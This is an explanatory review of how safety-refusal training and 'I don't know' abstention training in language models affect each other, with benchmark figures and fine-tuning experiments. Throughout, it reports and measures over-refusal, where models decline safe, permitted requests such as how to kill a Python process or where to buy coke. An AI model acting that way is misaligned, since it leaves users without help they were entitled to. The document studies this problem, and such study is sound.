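# Spillover between safety refusal training and knowledge-abstention training in language models

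## Two reasons to decline, and how spillover between them is measured

Large language models answer most requests, but developers train them to decline some for two reasons. The first is that an answer would do harm or break a policy, as when someone asks how to make a nerve agent. Declining for this reason is *safety refusal*, and the model should do it even when it could answer well. The second is that the model lacks the knowledge to answer. If someone asks for the birthplace of an obscure tennis player and the model has no reliable information about it, "I don't know" is a better reply than a plausible guess. Declining for this reason is *abstention*, which also includes declining questions that nobody could answer as asked, such as how long a made-up animal lives in the wild. *Noncompliance* covers both safety refusal and abstention.

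A model can overdo either kind of declining. Over-refusal is declining a safe request as if it were harmful, and over-abstention is declining a factual question that the model would have answered correctly. Spillover is when training aimed at one kind of declining changes the other. For example, a model trained to refuse harmful requests might start to decline ordinary trivia questions, or a model trained to say "I don't know" might start to decline safe requests.

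Researchers have not agreed on names for the two kinds of declining. *A Unified Mechanistic Analysis of Knowledge- and Safety-Based Refusals* (Son, Kim and colleagues, 2026) calls both "refusal". *Cannot or Should Not?* (von Recum, Schnabl and colleagues, 2024) divides refusals into "cannot" and "should not". *Know Your Limits* (Wen, Yao and colleagues, 2024), a survey, uses "abstention" for both. In its scheme, a system scores whether the question has an answer, how confident the model is in its reply, and how well the request and reply fit human values. The system declines outright if any score is zero.

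A single request can give a model both reasons to decline. Son and colleagues use the example of a user asking how to find a phone number. If the number is for an invented character in a novel, the model should abstain, since there is no number. If it is for a resident of the user's apartment building, the model should refuse on privacy grounds, and if it is for the Library of Congress or the building's management office, the model should answer. In the resident's case, the model almost certainly doesn't have the number either, so "I can't help with that" fits both reasons and doesn't show which one applied. Von Recum and colleagues had the same problem when they tried to sort refusals into separate categories. A text-only model asked for an explicit image is both not allowed to comply and unable to, so they settled for overlapping categories.

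### How developers train each kind

Models learn both kinds of declining largely in post-training, the stage after they have learned from a large body of text, when developers train them further on requests paired with good replies. In safety tuning, developers pair harmful requests with refusals and often add safe requests paired with ordinary answers. Some developers also use preference training, in which people or another model rank two replies to the same request and the training makes the preferred one more likely.

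Before training a model to abstain, a developer has to find out which questions that model can answer correctly, because this varies between models. Refusal training doesn't need this step, since a harmful request is harmful whichever model receives it. In *R-Tuning*, Zhang, Diao and colleagues (2023) ran a model over a set of questions with known answers and separated those it got right from those it got wrong. The questions it got right kept their answers as training targets. For the rest, the simplest version of the method replaces the true answer with one of 16 stock expressions of ignorance, such as "It is not known." The model then trains on the whole set. When asked what field Lee Alvin DuBridge worked in (physics), a model with ordinary fine-tuning replied "Music", while the model trained with the replaced answers replied that it did not know.

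Their main version keeps the true answer and appends "I am unsure" to it, so the model learns to answer and hedge in the same reply. They also tried a version without an answer key, in which they sampled ten replies to each question and marked as uncertain the half of the questions with the most varied replies. Both are forms of knowledge tuning. The weak point of knowledge tuning is the labelling, since a single wrong answer is enough to mark a question as unknown. *Utilize the Flow before Stepping into the Same River Twice* (2024) attributes over-abstention, which it calls over-refusal, to labels based only on correctness.

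### Spillover as a difference between two rates

Spillover in either direction is a rate after training minus the same rate before it, in percentage points:

- spillover from knowledge tuning = share of safe requests declined after training − share declined before;
- spillover from safety tuning = share of factual questions declined after training − share declined before.

If a model declines 8% of a set of safe requests before it learns to say "I don't know" and 20% of the same set afterward, the spillover is 12 percentage points. The spillover is negative if the model declines fewer of them afterward.

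The subtraction isolates the effect of training only if nothing else changed between the two measurements. A different system prompt, the standing instructions that a developer places before the user's message, can alter refusal rates. Röttger, Kirk and colleagues (2023) found in *XSTEST* that removing the original system prompt from Meta's Llama 2 cut its outright refusals of safe prompts from 38% to 14%, with no training. Fine-tuning on almost any data may also shift these rates somewhat, so careful experimenters train a second copy of the model on ordinary data and compare the two.

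### The usual tests

XSTest, by Röttger and colleagues, is the standard test for over-refusal. It has 250 safe prompts, 25 in each of ten types. Each prompt is a single handwritten English question that shares vocabulary with unsafe questions. Examples include how to kill a Python process, where to buy a can of coke, and how to build a weapon in Minecraft. A model's score on "XSTest-safe" is the share of these prompts it declines.

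A model that answered everything would get a perfect score on such a test, so XSTest adds 200 unsafe prompts. Röttger and colleagues made each one with the smallest edit that turns a safe prompt harmful, such as replacing the Python process with a person. The safe prompts are *contrast examples*, requests that a model should answer even though they resemble ones it should decline. (Röttger and colleagues use "contrast" for the unsafe prompts instead.) Developers can use contrast examples in training data as well as in tests.

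XSTest is small enough that one prompt is worth 0.4 percentage points, so a change of two points amounts to five prompts. Röttger and colleagues also warn that, although a failure on XSTest shows a specific weakness, a good score does not necessarily mean that the model does well elsewhere.

Researchers often take factual questions from two older datasets, TriviaQA and Natural Questions. TriviaQA was built to test reading comprehension, but its questions can also be asked without a text. Natural Questions consists of real queries typed into Google. *Can AI Assistants Know What They Don't Know?* (2024) uses both without a text, so the model has to answer from what it has stored. Few of these questions sound dangerous. This makes them useful for measuring spillover, because if a model declines many more of them after safety tuning, alarming vocabulary is unlikely to be the cause.

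### What a rise in declining costs

Each response to a factual question is correct, incorrect or declined, and Son and colleagues score their models this way. The three shares add up to 100%, so any rise in declining has to come out of the other two:

rise in declined = fall in correct + fall in incorrect

Take some invented figures for a model before and after safety tuning.

| | Correct | Incorrect | Declined |
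|---|---|---|---|
| Before | 60% | 30% | 10% |
| After | 50% | 15% | 35% |
| Change | −10 | −15 | +25 |

Declining rose by 25 points, while wrong answers fell by 15 points and correct answers by 10. Only the drop in correct answers is a loss, because a user loses nothing when "I don't know" replaces a wrong answer. Counting all 25 points as damage would overstate it by a factor of 2.5.

Another measure can mislead in the opposite direction. Zhang and colleagues define accuracy as correct answers divided by the questions the model was willing to answer. In the invented case, this accuracy rises from 67% (60 out of 90) to 77% (50 out of 65), although the model gives 10 fewer correct answers. Accuracy defined this way should be reported with the share of questions answered.

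These are all net changes, so they do not show how the response to each question changed. Suppose there are 100 questions. Two different cases would produce the same table. In the first, the model declines 25 questions it used to answer correctly and correctly answers 15 it used to get wrong. In the second, further training damages what the model knew, so it gets 10 questions wrong that it used to answer correctly, and it declines 25 it used to get wrong. Over-abstention in the strict sense is 25 questions in the first case and zero in the second. Distinguishing the cases requires comparing the model's responses to each question before and after training.

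### Why one kind of training might raise the other

The usual training objective depends only on the wording of the reply, so it does not separate the two reasons for declining. Fine-tuning trains the model to give high probability to each word of the target reply, given the request and the words so far, by minimising the average of −log P over those words. The two kinds of reply are often worded alike. Safety refusals tend to open with "I'm sorry" or "I cannot", and so do many abstentions. When Son and colleagues decoded the internal signal that the two kinds of refusal share in a Llama model, it favoured words such as "sorry" and "regret" over "yes" and "sure". Because a model writes from left to right, a reply that starts with an apology tends to end as a refusal.

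Training can therefore lower the loss by making such openings more likely on all requests. Suppose a fraction *p* of the training examples open with a decline, and the model has learned nothing that distinguishes them from the others. If it opens with a decline with probability *q*, its average loss on the opening is −*p* log *q* − (1 − *p*) log(1 − *q*), which is lowest at *q* = *p*. Such a model does best by declining half of all requests if it trains on an even mix of refusals and answers, and all of them if it trains on refusals alone. Requests paired with answers raise the loss from declining everything. Contrast examples should help most, because a crude rule based on vocabulary also fails on them. CoCoNot, a training and test set in which safety is one of five categories of request to decline, includes contrast examples for this reason.

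However, training may teach a model a narrow rule as easily as a broad one, because a pre-trained model already separates questions about nerve agents from questions about tennis players. Röttger and colleagues attribute over-refusal to a narrow oversensitivity to words such as "kill". This oversensitivity would raise the score on XSTest-safe without affecting how the model responds to most trivia questions.

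### Counting refusals

Every rate above depends on how a person or program decides whether a response is a refusal. Keyword matching, which looks for stock phrases, takes little compute but makes obvious mistakes. When a user asked how to dispose of a dead hamster, GPT-4 began its answer with "I'm sorry to hear about your hamster", and Röttger and colleagues' matcher counted it as a refusal. Alternatively, a second language model can read the response and label it.

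The two methods can give very different refusal rates. For Llama 2 with its original system prompt, Röttger and colleagues' human annotators found that the model fully refused 38% of the safe prompts and partly refused another 21.6%. Keyword matching on the same responses gave a refusal rate of 48.4%, while using GPT-4 as judge gave 30.4% full and 5.6% partial refusal. The total therefore ranged from 36% to about 60% depending on the method, though the broad ranking of the models they tested stayed the same.

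Newer classifiers detect refusals more accurately than keyword matching. In *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (2026), a classifier called WildGuard agreed with the human consensus on 96.3% of responses to XSTest, compared with 90.0% for keyword matching, though the annotators disagreed about replies that complied in part. Studies also define refusal differently: *Evaluation Awareness Beyond English* (2026) counts a reply that offers a safe alternative as a refusal, while another study might count it as help. Model judges can also fail. In *RefusalBench* (2026), one judge labeled 58.1% of the responses it evaluated as non-responsive, but manual inspection found long technical answers among them.

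A judge that errs by the same amount before and after training has little effect on the difference between the two rates, but its error can change if training changes the model's wording. None of the 16 expressions of ignorance in *R-Tuning* begins with "I'm sorry", "as an AI" or "I cannot", the openings that Röttger and colleagues' matcher detects. If a model learned to say "It is impossible to know" and began saying it in response to safe requests, that matcher could classify the responses as full compliance and miss the spillover.

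The opposite error is also possible. XSTest contains questions with no sensible answer, such as one about James Bond's social security number, and its human annotators counted a reply that pointed this out as compliance. This rule applies to three of the ten types of safe prompt, or 75 of the 250 prompts. A cruder judge would count such replies as refusals, so knowledge tuning that made a model better at spotting these questions would look like spillover.

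Few judges record the reason for a refusal. The judge model in *You Shouldn't Have Asked* (2026) does label the stated rationale, and the researchers chose that model by comparison with 100 human-adjudicated examples. Son and colleagues' judge for factual questions gives "I don't know" and a policy refusal the same label. That is enough for the three-way count, but it doesn't show whether a model that declines more trivia after safety tuning says it doesn't know or cites policy. Their published judge prompt for XSTest has a more serious gap. It separates only replies that give actionable harmful help from all others, so a useful answer about killing a Python process and a flat refusal to discuss it get the same label. Son and colleagues must therefore have used some further rule to calculate the refusal rates they report for safe prompts.

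## What released models show

Evidence that safety-tuned models decline factual questions goes back at least to Llama 2, which Meta released in July 2023. Röttger and colleagues tested the 70-billion-parameter chat version, with Meta's original system prompt, on the 250 safe XSTest prompts. It fully refused 95 of them, the 38% given above. When asked where to buy a can of coke, it replied that the question contained an illegal request. It also declined a question about killing someone in Call of Duty, even though its reply said the question concerned a video game. It fully refused 24 of the 25 prompts that, like this one, put an alarming word in a safe setting, and partly refused the other.

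Three of the ten prompt types are plain factual questions about definitions ("What is LSD?"), historical events ("What happened on the Trail of Tears?") and public facts, such as Queen Elizabeth II's birth date. Of the 25 questions in each type, Llama 2 fully refused 10 about definitions, 8 about historical events and 3 about public facts. These 21 refusals make up 28% of the factual questions, compared with 42% of the other safe prompts. A model of this size could presumably have answered most of the 21 correctly. When asked where Rishi Sunak, then the British prime minister, had his office, Llama 2 replied that it could not give the location of any specific individual.

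However, these refusals are weak evidence of spillover into ordinary trivia, because the XSTest questions all share vocabulary with unsafe ones. The refusals also depended heavily on the system prompt. Without it, Llama 2 fully refused only 3 of the 75 factual questions. A safety prompt doesn't always make a model refuse factual questions. With one, Mistral's 7B model fully refused 9.6% of all the safe prompts but none of the factual ones.

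GPT-4 fully refused 16 of the 250 safe prompts, and 13 of these asked for private details about fictional characters, where no such details exist. It scored badly on them because it nearly always gave a stock apology instead of pointing out that the character was invented. Most of its measured over-refusal was therefore on questions where abstention would have been correct.

Some later models still refuse factual questions with alarming words in them. *Beyond Over-Refusal* (Yuan, Nie and colleagues, 2025) tested four models on a new set of prompts modelled on XSTest. All four answered every definition question, including one about the chemical composition of sarin gas. DeepSeek-R1 and Llama 3.3 also answered all 25 historical questions, but DeepSeek-Coder refused 20% of them and Qwen2-VL, a model for images and text, refused 48%. The paper reports Qwen2-VL's total refusal rate on safe prompts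 as 57.2% in the text but 27.4% in the table, and its rates by prompt type support the lower figure.

### OR-Bench's comparison of 32 models

XSTest soon became too easy to distinguish between the strongest models. In *OR-Bench*, Cui, Chiang and colleagues (2024) built a much larger test using prompts written by a model. They had Mixtral, which has few safety restrictions, write 2,000 harmful requests in each of ten categories and then rewrite each one as five requests that sound harmful but are safe. Three other models classified each rewrite as safe or harmful, and Cui and colleagues kept those that a majority classified as safe. They estimate that just under 2% of the remaining prompts are harmful. The full set has 80,000 of these prompts, and a separate set has 600 harmful ones.

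Cui and colleagues used a subset of about 1,000 hard prompts for their main comparison of 32 models from eight families. They ran the models without system prompts and used GPT-4 to identify refusals. The rates varied enormously, even within a family:

| Model | Hard safe prompts declined |
|---|---|
| Claude 2.1 | 99.8% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 43.8% |
| Llama 2 70B | 96.0% |
| Llama 3 70B | 37.7% |
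| Llama 3.1 70B | 3.0% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo, March 2023 | 57.4% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo, January 2024 | 12.7% |
| Gemini 1.0 Pro | 9.7% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 88.0% |

These percentages overstate how often the models would refuse users. Cui and colleagues chose the hard prompts because several of the largest or newest models had already refused them, which inflates those models' rates in particular. On the full set, Claude 2.1 refused 73% of the prompts.

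Across the 32 models, those that declined more harmful prompts also tended to decline more safe ones, with a rank correlation of 0.89. This trade-off also appears over time in GPT-3.5 Turbo, whose January 2024 version declined few safe prompts but only 62% of the harmful ones. It has persisted in some later releases. Anthropic found that Claude Sonnet 5 refused malicious coding requests much more reliably than Sonnet 4.6 but also over-refused more. However, a model can improve on both measures. According to the model summaries on Anthropic's Transparency Hub (2026), Claude Haiku 5.5 refused 84.3% of harmful coding requests, up from 66.6% for Haiku 4.5, and helped with 98.9% of permitted security requests, up from 88.7%.

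OR-Bench found a correlation of 0.89 between safety refusal and over-refusal. It includes no ordinary trivia and doesn't test what a model knows, so it doesn't show whether the models that over-refuse also say "I don't know" more often.

### Models with figures for both kinds of declining

Answering that question requires an abstention score for the same models. *AbstentionBench* (Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) tested 20 models on 20 datasets with more than 35,000 unanswerable questions. Some questions have no known answer, some rest on a false premise, and some lack essential information. For instance, a user asks how much of a drug to give her dog and states the dose per kilogram, but not the dog's weight. The paper left out refusals on safety or policy grounds. Its main measure is recall, the share of unanswerable questions on which the model abstains.

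Several models tested for abstention also appear in OR-Bench. Within Llama 3.1, over-refusal on OR-Bench's hard safe prompts was 31.0% for the 8-billion-parameter model, 3.0% for the 70-billion one and 6.0% for the 405-billion one, while average abstention hardly changed. GPT-4o was one of the two best models at abstaining, and its two versions in OR-Bench declined 6.7% and 13.0% of these prompts. Gemini 1.5 Pro also ranked fairly high on abstention but declined 88.0%. So among these models, good abstention scores occurred with both very low and very high over-refusal.

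This comparison can't show spillover from safety tuning, because it uses recall on unanswerable questions, and spillover would appear as abstention on questions the model could answer. Kirichenko and colleagues also measured precision, the share of a model's abstentions that were warranted, and found it generally high. That is some evidence against widespread over-abstention, though high precision is easier to reach on a test with many unanswerable questions. If 60% of the questions were unanswerable, a model that abstained at random would have a precision of about 60%.

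Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, two configurations of one model, reports results on both safety refusal and abstention. On factual questions without web search, Mythos 5.1 abstained less than Mythos 5 and gave more correct and more incorrect answers. It also gave undesirable responses to single harmful requests somewhat more often than other recent Claude models. Both changes would fit a general shift towards answering, but over-refusal was already rare.

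Claude Sonnet 5.5 changed in a similar way. Anthropic marked each reply to its factual questions as right, wrong or declined. Sonnet 5.5 gave more right answers than Sonnet 5 and slightly more wrong ones, so it must have declined fewer questions. It also refused fewer requests in a test of political even-handedness. But in simulated conversations, it dodged sensitive political or social questions about as often as Sonnet 5 did.

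Whether over-refusal rises or falls from one model to the next can also depend on the test. *Section 8*, part of a third-party summary of Anthropic's tests of Claude Mythos Preview, reports that the model refused 0.04% of benign requests, down from 0.67% for Claude Opus 4.6. But refusals in the political test rose from 4.0% to 13.5%. *Honesty & Hallucinations*, from the same summary, reports that Mythos Preview was correct on 60.1% of a set of factual questions chosen for difficulty and unsure on 12.9%.

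Many over-refusal rates for new models are now too close to zero to show whether models that abstain more on factual questions also over-refuse more. Haiku 5.5 refused one of 300 legitimate election requests (0.33%), and Haiku 4.5 refused none. A difference of one request can't reveal a link, even if one exists.

### Three released models on the same tests

A cleaner comparison comes from Son and colleagues, who tested three released models of similar size before giving them any further training. All three took the same factual and safety tests:

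| Model | TriviaQA correct | TriviaQA declined | Natural Questions declined | XSTest safe declined | XSTest unsafe declined |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | 63.1% | 17.2% | 31.4% | 26.4% | 100% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 45.3% | 24.5% | 34.9% | 35.3% | 99.0% |
| Gemma-2-9B | 68.2% | 12.2% | 39.8% | 82.8% | 78.0% |

Gemma declines safe XSTest prompts by far the most of the three models, but it declines TriviaQA questions the least. If one general tendency to decline drove both rates, Gemma should be near the top on both. On Natural Questions, however, the models rank in the same order as on the safe prompts. The rank correlation with over-refusal is +1 for Natural Questions, compared with −0.5 for TriviaQA. With only three models, a perfect match in order would happen by chance one time in six, so neither result is strong evidence.

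Differences in knowledge explain part of the pattern. Qwen declines more trivia questions than Llama, but it also answers far fewer correctly, so there are more questions on which it should abstain. Among the TriviaQA questions that each model did not answer correctly, Llama declined 46%, Qwen 45% and Gemma 38%, so the gap between Llama and Qwen almost disappears. On Natural Questions, Llama declined 43% of such questions, Qwen 40% and Gemma 54%. Gemma's rate is the lowest of the three on TriviaQA but the highest on Natural Questions, so whether it is unusually willing to abstain depends on the dataset.

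Gemma's safety figures are also odd because it declined a larger share of the safe XSTest prompts than of the unsafe ones, although each unsafe prompt is a harmful edit of a safe one. Oversensitivity to alarming words would raise both rates, but it wouldn't make the safe version more likely to be declined. The scoring may be at fault, since the labels in the published judge prompt are ambiguous. Qwen's unrounded rate of 35.25% is a smaller sign of a problem, because it corresponds to 88.125 of the 250 safe prompts, which isn't a whole number.

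On OR-Bench, which offers a rough check, Gemma-2-9B declined 80.0% of the hard safe prompts and Llama-3-8B declined 69.3%. Gemma probably does over-refuse more than Llama, but the gap is 11 points on OR-Bench, compared with 56 in Son and colleagues' figures. The two tests differ in difficulty, so the gaps needn't match, but I would not base an argument on the 82.8% figure.

### Why these comparisons cannot isolate a cause

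Even with perfect scoring and many more models, a correlation between the two kinds of declining would not establish spillover. Suppose *K* is the amount of knowledge tuning a model received and *S* the amount of safety tuning. In a simple linear model, the share of factual questions it declines is *A* = *aK* + *sS*, and the share of safe requests it declines is *R* = *rS* + *kK*. The two spillover effects are *s* (from safety tuning to factual questions) and *k* (from knowledge tuning to safe requests). Across models, the covariance between the two rates is then

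cov(*A*, *R*) = (*ar* + *sk*) cov(*K*, *S*) + *ak* var(*K*) + *sr* var(*S*).

Without spillover, *s* and *k* are zero, but the term *ar* cov(*K*, *S*) remains. If *a* and *r* are positive, this term is positive whenever developers who do more safety tuning also do more knowledge tuning. A cautious company might well do more of both, and its models would then decline more trivia questions and more safe requests than a rival's, even without spillover.

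Correcting for this would require knowing *K* and *S* for each model, and developers rarely publish them. Son and colleagues point out that released models learn to refuse through different and often undisclosed training. For example, Anthropic's public summary of Sonnet 5.5 describes the aim of the model's post-training but does not give the number of refusal or abstention examples.

The equation also leaves out other differences between models. How much a model knows affects how often it has reason to abstain, as with Qwen and Llama. Model size can change over-refusal while barely changing abstention, as in Llama 3.1. Developers also set different refusal policies, so one company may want its model to decline a request that another company would want answered.

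Training that targets neither safety refusal nor knowledge abstention can also affect how often a model abstains. Kirichenko and colleagues compared two models trained for step-by-step reasoning with the models they were built from and found that abstention fell by 24% on average. An older model without this training might therefore abstain more than its successor for reasons unrelated to safety.

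The absence of a correlation would also be inconclusive, because developers repair some side effects before or after release. For example, after early results from Röttger and colleagues and other criticism, Meta removed Llama 2's system prompt, which reduced the model's refusals of safe prompts. If a developer finds that knowledge tuning has made a model decline safe requests, it can add contrast examples until the problem disappears, and the released model will not show the spillover.

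## Experiments that train one kind of declining and test both

A researcher can avoid most of these problems by giving a model further training and comparing it with the original, since both versions have the same size, initial knowledge and earlier training. Son and colleagues did this with Llama-3-8B, Qwen2.5-7B and Gemma-2-9B, the three models whose scores before further training appear above. They mainly wanted to study what happens inside a model when it declines, so they needed models that reliably declined for both reasons. They trained several versions of each model, gave them all the same tests and chose one version for the main study. An appendix gives the results for every version, which amount to an experiment on spillover in both directions.

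Each of the three models received five separate treatments: knowledge tuning alone, safety tuning alone, knowledge tuning followed by safety tuning, the same two in reverse, and a single run on both datasets shuffled together. With the three originals, this makes 18 versions. Training was full-parameter, meaning it could change every weight in the model, and made three passes through the data.

The tests included TriviaQA, Natural Questions and XSTest. Son and colleagues added AdvBench, a list of harmful instructions, and two tests of general ability, MMLU (multiple-choice questions on academic subjects) and GSM8K (school-level maths problems). GPT-5 judged the replies.

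### The two training methods

The knowledge tuning uses CRaFT, a method from *Utilize the Flow before Stepping into the Same River Twice* that tries to fix two problems with labelling questions only by whether the model got them right. First, two very similar questions can get opposite labels because the model got one right and the other wrong. Second, fine-tuning changes what a model can recall, so a question labelled "I don't know" may become answerable during training.

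CRaFT samples ten answers to each question. The share of right answers is the question's correctness, and the average similarity between the ten answers is its certainty. CRaFT then trains a trial copy of the model on about 1,000 questions that the model already answers correctly and consistently, and measures correctness again. If the copy has improved on a question that the original usually got wrong, CRaFT drops the question. Llama-3-8B improved on about 12% of the TriviaQA questions that it had originally got right less than half the time. From the remaining questions, CRaFT keeps the known questions with the highest certainty, paired with their answers, and the unknown questions with the lowest certainty, paired with "I don't know".

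The resulting training set has four "I don't know" replies for every answer. By the earlier training-loss calculation, a model that learned nothing about which questions it knew would do best by declining 80% of them. In the method's original tests, Llama-3-8B declined about 46% of TriviaQA questions after CRaFT, so it had learned to distinguish many of the questions it knew from those it didn't. But CRaFT still leans towards declining, as the model answered only 43.5% of the questions correctly, compared with 53.9% for the untouched model under the same prompt. Labelling by correctness alone gave slightly more right answers (45.4%) but also more wrong ones (13.2%, compared with 10.9% for CRaFT).

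The safety tuning uses *FalseReject* (Zhang, Xu and colleagues, 2025), a dataset with about 15,000 training prompts that sound harmful but are safe. One language model wrote prompts meant to look unsafe, and a second judged whether they really were. A prompt was kept only if at least one of four other models refused it and a final check found it harmless. Each prompt comes with a long answer that sets out a safe and an unsafe reading of the request, responds to the safe reading in detail, explains the concern about the unsafe one, and closes with a call for caution.

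None of these answers is meant to be a flat refusal. Safety tuning usually includes harmful requests paired with refusals, but FalseReject is made of contrast examples, and Son and colleagues don't mention adding any harmful requests. If they added none, their experiment tests whether training a model to give careful answers to alarming requests changes how often it declines ordinary questions.

Son and colleagues also used the FalseReject data differently from Zhang and colleagues, who created it. Zhang and colleagues started from base models, which had not yet learned to follow instructions, and mixed 1,300 FalseReject examples with 12,000 general ones. Son and colleagues started from finished chat models and do not mention mixing in general examples. In Zhang and colleagues' tests on Llama-3-8B, adding the FalseReject examples slightly raised scores on MMLU (from 52.2% to 54.0%) and GSM8K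 (from 51.3% to 51.5%), compared with training on general data alone.

### What safety tuning did to factual questions

After safety tuning, all three models declined more TriviaQA questions, with the share rising from 17.2% to 32.3% for Llama, from 24.5% to 40.0% for Qwen and from 12.2% to 41.9% for Gemma. The share they declined on Natural Questions also rose, by 27, 20 and 13 points.

The next table compares safety tuning with knowledge tuning, splitting each rise in declining on TriviaQA into lost correct answers and lost incorrect ones. The last column gives accuracy on the questions the model answered, before and after training.

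| Model and training | Declined | Correct | Incorrect | Accuracy when answering |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, safety | +15.1 | −14.6 | −0.6 | 76% → 72% |
| Llama, knowledge | +22.5 | −11.5 | −11.0 | 76% → 86% |
| Qwen, safety | +15.5 | −5.8 | −9.7 | 60% → 66% |
| Qwen, knowledge | +20.7 | −1.4 | −19.3 | 60% → 80% |
| Gemma, safety | +29.7 | −22.7 | −7.0 | 78% → 78% |
| Gemma, knowledge | +25.3 | −15.0 | −10.3 | 78% → 85% |

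If training made a model decline at random, the numbers of right and wrong answers would fall by the same proportion, and its accuracy on the questions it answered would stay the same. Safety tuning had almost exactly this effect on Gemma. Knowledge tuning did better than random declining in every model, as expected, since it is meant to replace wrong answers.

Llama's safety tuning did worse than declining at random, which would have removed about 11.5 points of correct answers and 3.6 points of wrong ones. Instead, correct answers fell by 14.6 points and wrong ones by 0.6. Either the model declined the questions it knew best, or the training also damaged its ability to answer. The second explanation has some support, because Llama's MMLU score fell from 62.9% to 57.4%. The models that lost more correct trivia answers also lost more on MMLU, where Gemma fell 14.5 points, Llama 5.5 and Qwen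 1.5. However, the MMLU figures don't separate wrong answers from refusals, so refusals of multiple-choice questions could also explain these drops.

After safety tuning, most of Qwen's extra declining on TriviaQA replaced wrong answers. On Natural Questions, its correct answers rose slightly, from 13.1% to 14.7%, while its wrong answers fell from 52.1% to 30.4%. Safety tuning raised factual declining in all three models, but it greatly reduced correct answers only in Llama and Gemma.

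It is unclear why FalseReject would have this effect. Shared apologies are an unlikely cause, since its answers are written to avoid direct refusals. The training may have taught a general caution that carried over to trivia. Alternatively, the models may have learned to open by discussing different readings of the question and reached the length limit before answering. Son and colleagues capped replies at 256 tokens, around 200 words, and told their judge to count a reply with no usable answer as a refusal. Reading a sample of the declined answers would probably settle this, but the paper doesn't include one.

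Safety tuning also reduced over-refusal. The share of safe XSTest prompts declined fell from 26.4% to 12.4% for Llama and from 35.3% to 20.4% for Qwen, but only from 82.8% to 79.6% for Gemma. A developer who watched XSTest alone would have concluded that Llama had become less inclined to decline, even though it now declined nearly twice as many trivia questions. These opposite changes are also evidence against a single general tendency to decline.

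### What knowledge tuning did to safe requests

Spillover in the other direction was larger in two of the models. After knowledge tuning, Llama declined 59.6% of the safe XSTest prompts, up from 26.4%, and Qwen declined 54.8%, up from 35.3%. With 250 prompts, the sampling error on such a difference is roughly 4 points, which is too small to explain either rise.

Refusals of harmful requests did not rise to match. On the unsafe XSTest prompts, they fell from 100% to 97% in Llama and from 99% to 94.5% in Qwen. The gap between the refusal rates for unsafe and safe prompts, which measures how well a model tells the two apart, fell from 74 points to 37 in Llama and from 64 to 40 in Qwen. However, both models declined more of the AdvBench prompts, by 10 and 12 points.

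Part of the rise on safe prompts may be legitimate abstention. Son and colleagues' judge prompt for XSTest groups non-answers such as "I don't know" with refusals. Of the 250 safe prompts, 75 have no sensible answer, and a model fresh from knowledge tuning might well reply "I don't know" to them. These 75 could account for all of Qwen's rise, which is about 49 prompts. Llama's rise is 83 prompts, so at least 8 must come from other prompts even if Llama switched from answering to declining on all 75, which is unlikely.

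Whether the rest counts as over-refusal in the strict sense depends on the wording of the replies. If Llama answers "I don't know" when someone asks how to kill a Python process, it has declined a safe request, but not because it treated the request as harmful. The user gets no help either way, but the distinction matters to a developer because misplaced claims of ignorance and oversensitivity to alarming words need different remedies.

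Gemma moved the opposite way, from 82.8% to 68.6%. This would be negative spillover if the starting figure is correct, but that figure looked doubtful above and needs checking before we can say whether Gemma got better or worse. After knowledge tuning, Gemma declined all the unsafe prompts, so it no longer declined more safe prompts than unsafe ones. It also declined more safe prompts than either of the other knowledge-tuned models, though all three declined more than half of them.

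### The order of training

Developers usually want both kinds of declining, so the combined treatments matter more in practice than the single ones. The results depended heavily on the order:

| Training | Safe XSTest declined: Llama | Qwen | Gemma | TriviaQA correct: Llama | Qwen | Gemma |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 26.4% | 35.3% | 82.8% | 63.1% | 45.3% | 68.2% |
| Knowledge only | 59.6% | 54.8% | 68.6% | 51.6% | 43.8% | 53.3% |
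| Safety only | 12.4% | 20.4% | 79.6% | 48.5% | 39.5% | 45.5% |
| Knowledge, then safety | 15.2% | 18.2% | 32.4% | 57.5% | 44.8% | 67.5% |
| Safety, then knowledge | 74.8% | 65.8% | 84.2% | 42.2% | 41.1% | 43.6% |
| Shuffled together | 16.0% | 22.4% | 35.8% | 37.9% | 40.3% | 42.7% |

Training on knowledge first and safety second gave the best combination in all three models, and Son and colleagues used those versions in their main study. Models trained in the opposite order declined almost everything that looked difficult. Llama, for example, declined 75% of safe XSTest prompts, 82% of Natural Questions and 95% of AdvBench.

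Son and colleagues suggest that when safety training comes first, it broadly suppresses answering before knowledge tuning can teach the model to decline selectively. A simpler explanation would be that a model mostly behaves as its latest training taught it to. If so, a model trained in either order should resemble one given only the second kind of training.

On the safe XSTest prompts, the simpler explanation works fairly well for Llama and Qwen, whose knowledge-then-safety versions are within 3 points of their safety-only versions. Son and colleagues' explanation does poorly here because the safety stage had not suppressed Llama's answers to these prompts. Llama declined only 12.4% of them after that stage, and the rise to 74.8% came entirely during the knowledge stage.

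But recency explains only part of the results. Safety-then-knowledge ended 11 to 16 points above knowledge tuning alone in all three models, so the safety stage still had an effect after the knowledge stage. On AdvBench, Llama declined 31% of prompts after knowledge tuning alone and 95% when safety tuning came first. One guess that fits these figures is that the safety stage taught the models to notice alarming requests and give them long, careful answers. The knowledge stage, with its short answers and many "I don't know" replies, would then have removed the careful answers but not the wariness, so the models declined instead. If so, most of the extra declines would be "I don't know" replies to prompts with alarming words in them.

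The trivia results are harder to fit to either explanation. If recency explained them, knowledge-then-safety tuning should give about as many correct answers as safety tuning alone, but it gave 9 points more in Llama, 5 in Qwen and 22 in Gemma. It also gave more than knowledge tuning alone. Safety tuning lowered the untouched Llama's correct answers by 14.6 points, but raised them by 5.9 points when Llama had already been through knowledge tuning. In Gemma, it lowered them by 22.7 points without prior knowledge tuning and raised them by 14.2 with it. Since the direction of the spillover to factual questions depended on the starting point, the 15-point rise in Llama's declining shouldn't be quoted as a fixed effect of the FalseReject data.

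Knowledge tuning cut Llama's GSM8K score from 65.5% to 42.3% and Qwen's from 62.6% to 37.5%, while their MMLU scores rose a little. Models generally solve word problems better if they write out the steps, whereas a multiple-choice question needs only a letter. CRaFT's short target replies may have trained the models to skip the steps, and FalseReject's long explanations may have trained them to write the steps out again, since the GSM8K scores recovered to 66.6% and 70.1% after the second stage. Trivia answers could have recovered for a similar reason, if the model had become too quick to give a short "I don't know".

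After the safety stage, the models still kept most of what knowledge tuning had taught them about when to abstain. Llama's wrong answers on TriviaQA stayed at 12.0%, down from the original 19.8%, and Gemma's stayed at 8.8%, down from 19.6%. The final versions were right on 79% to 88% of the questions they answered.

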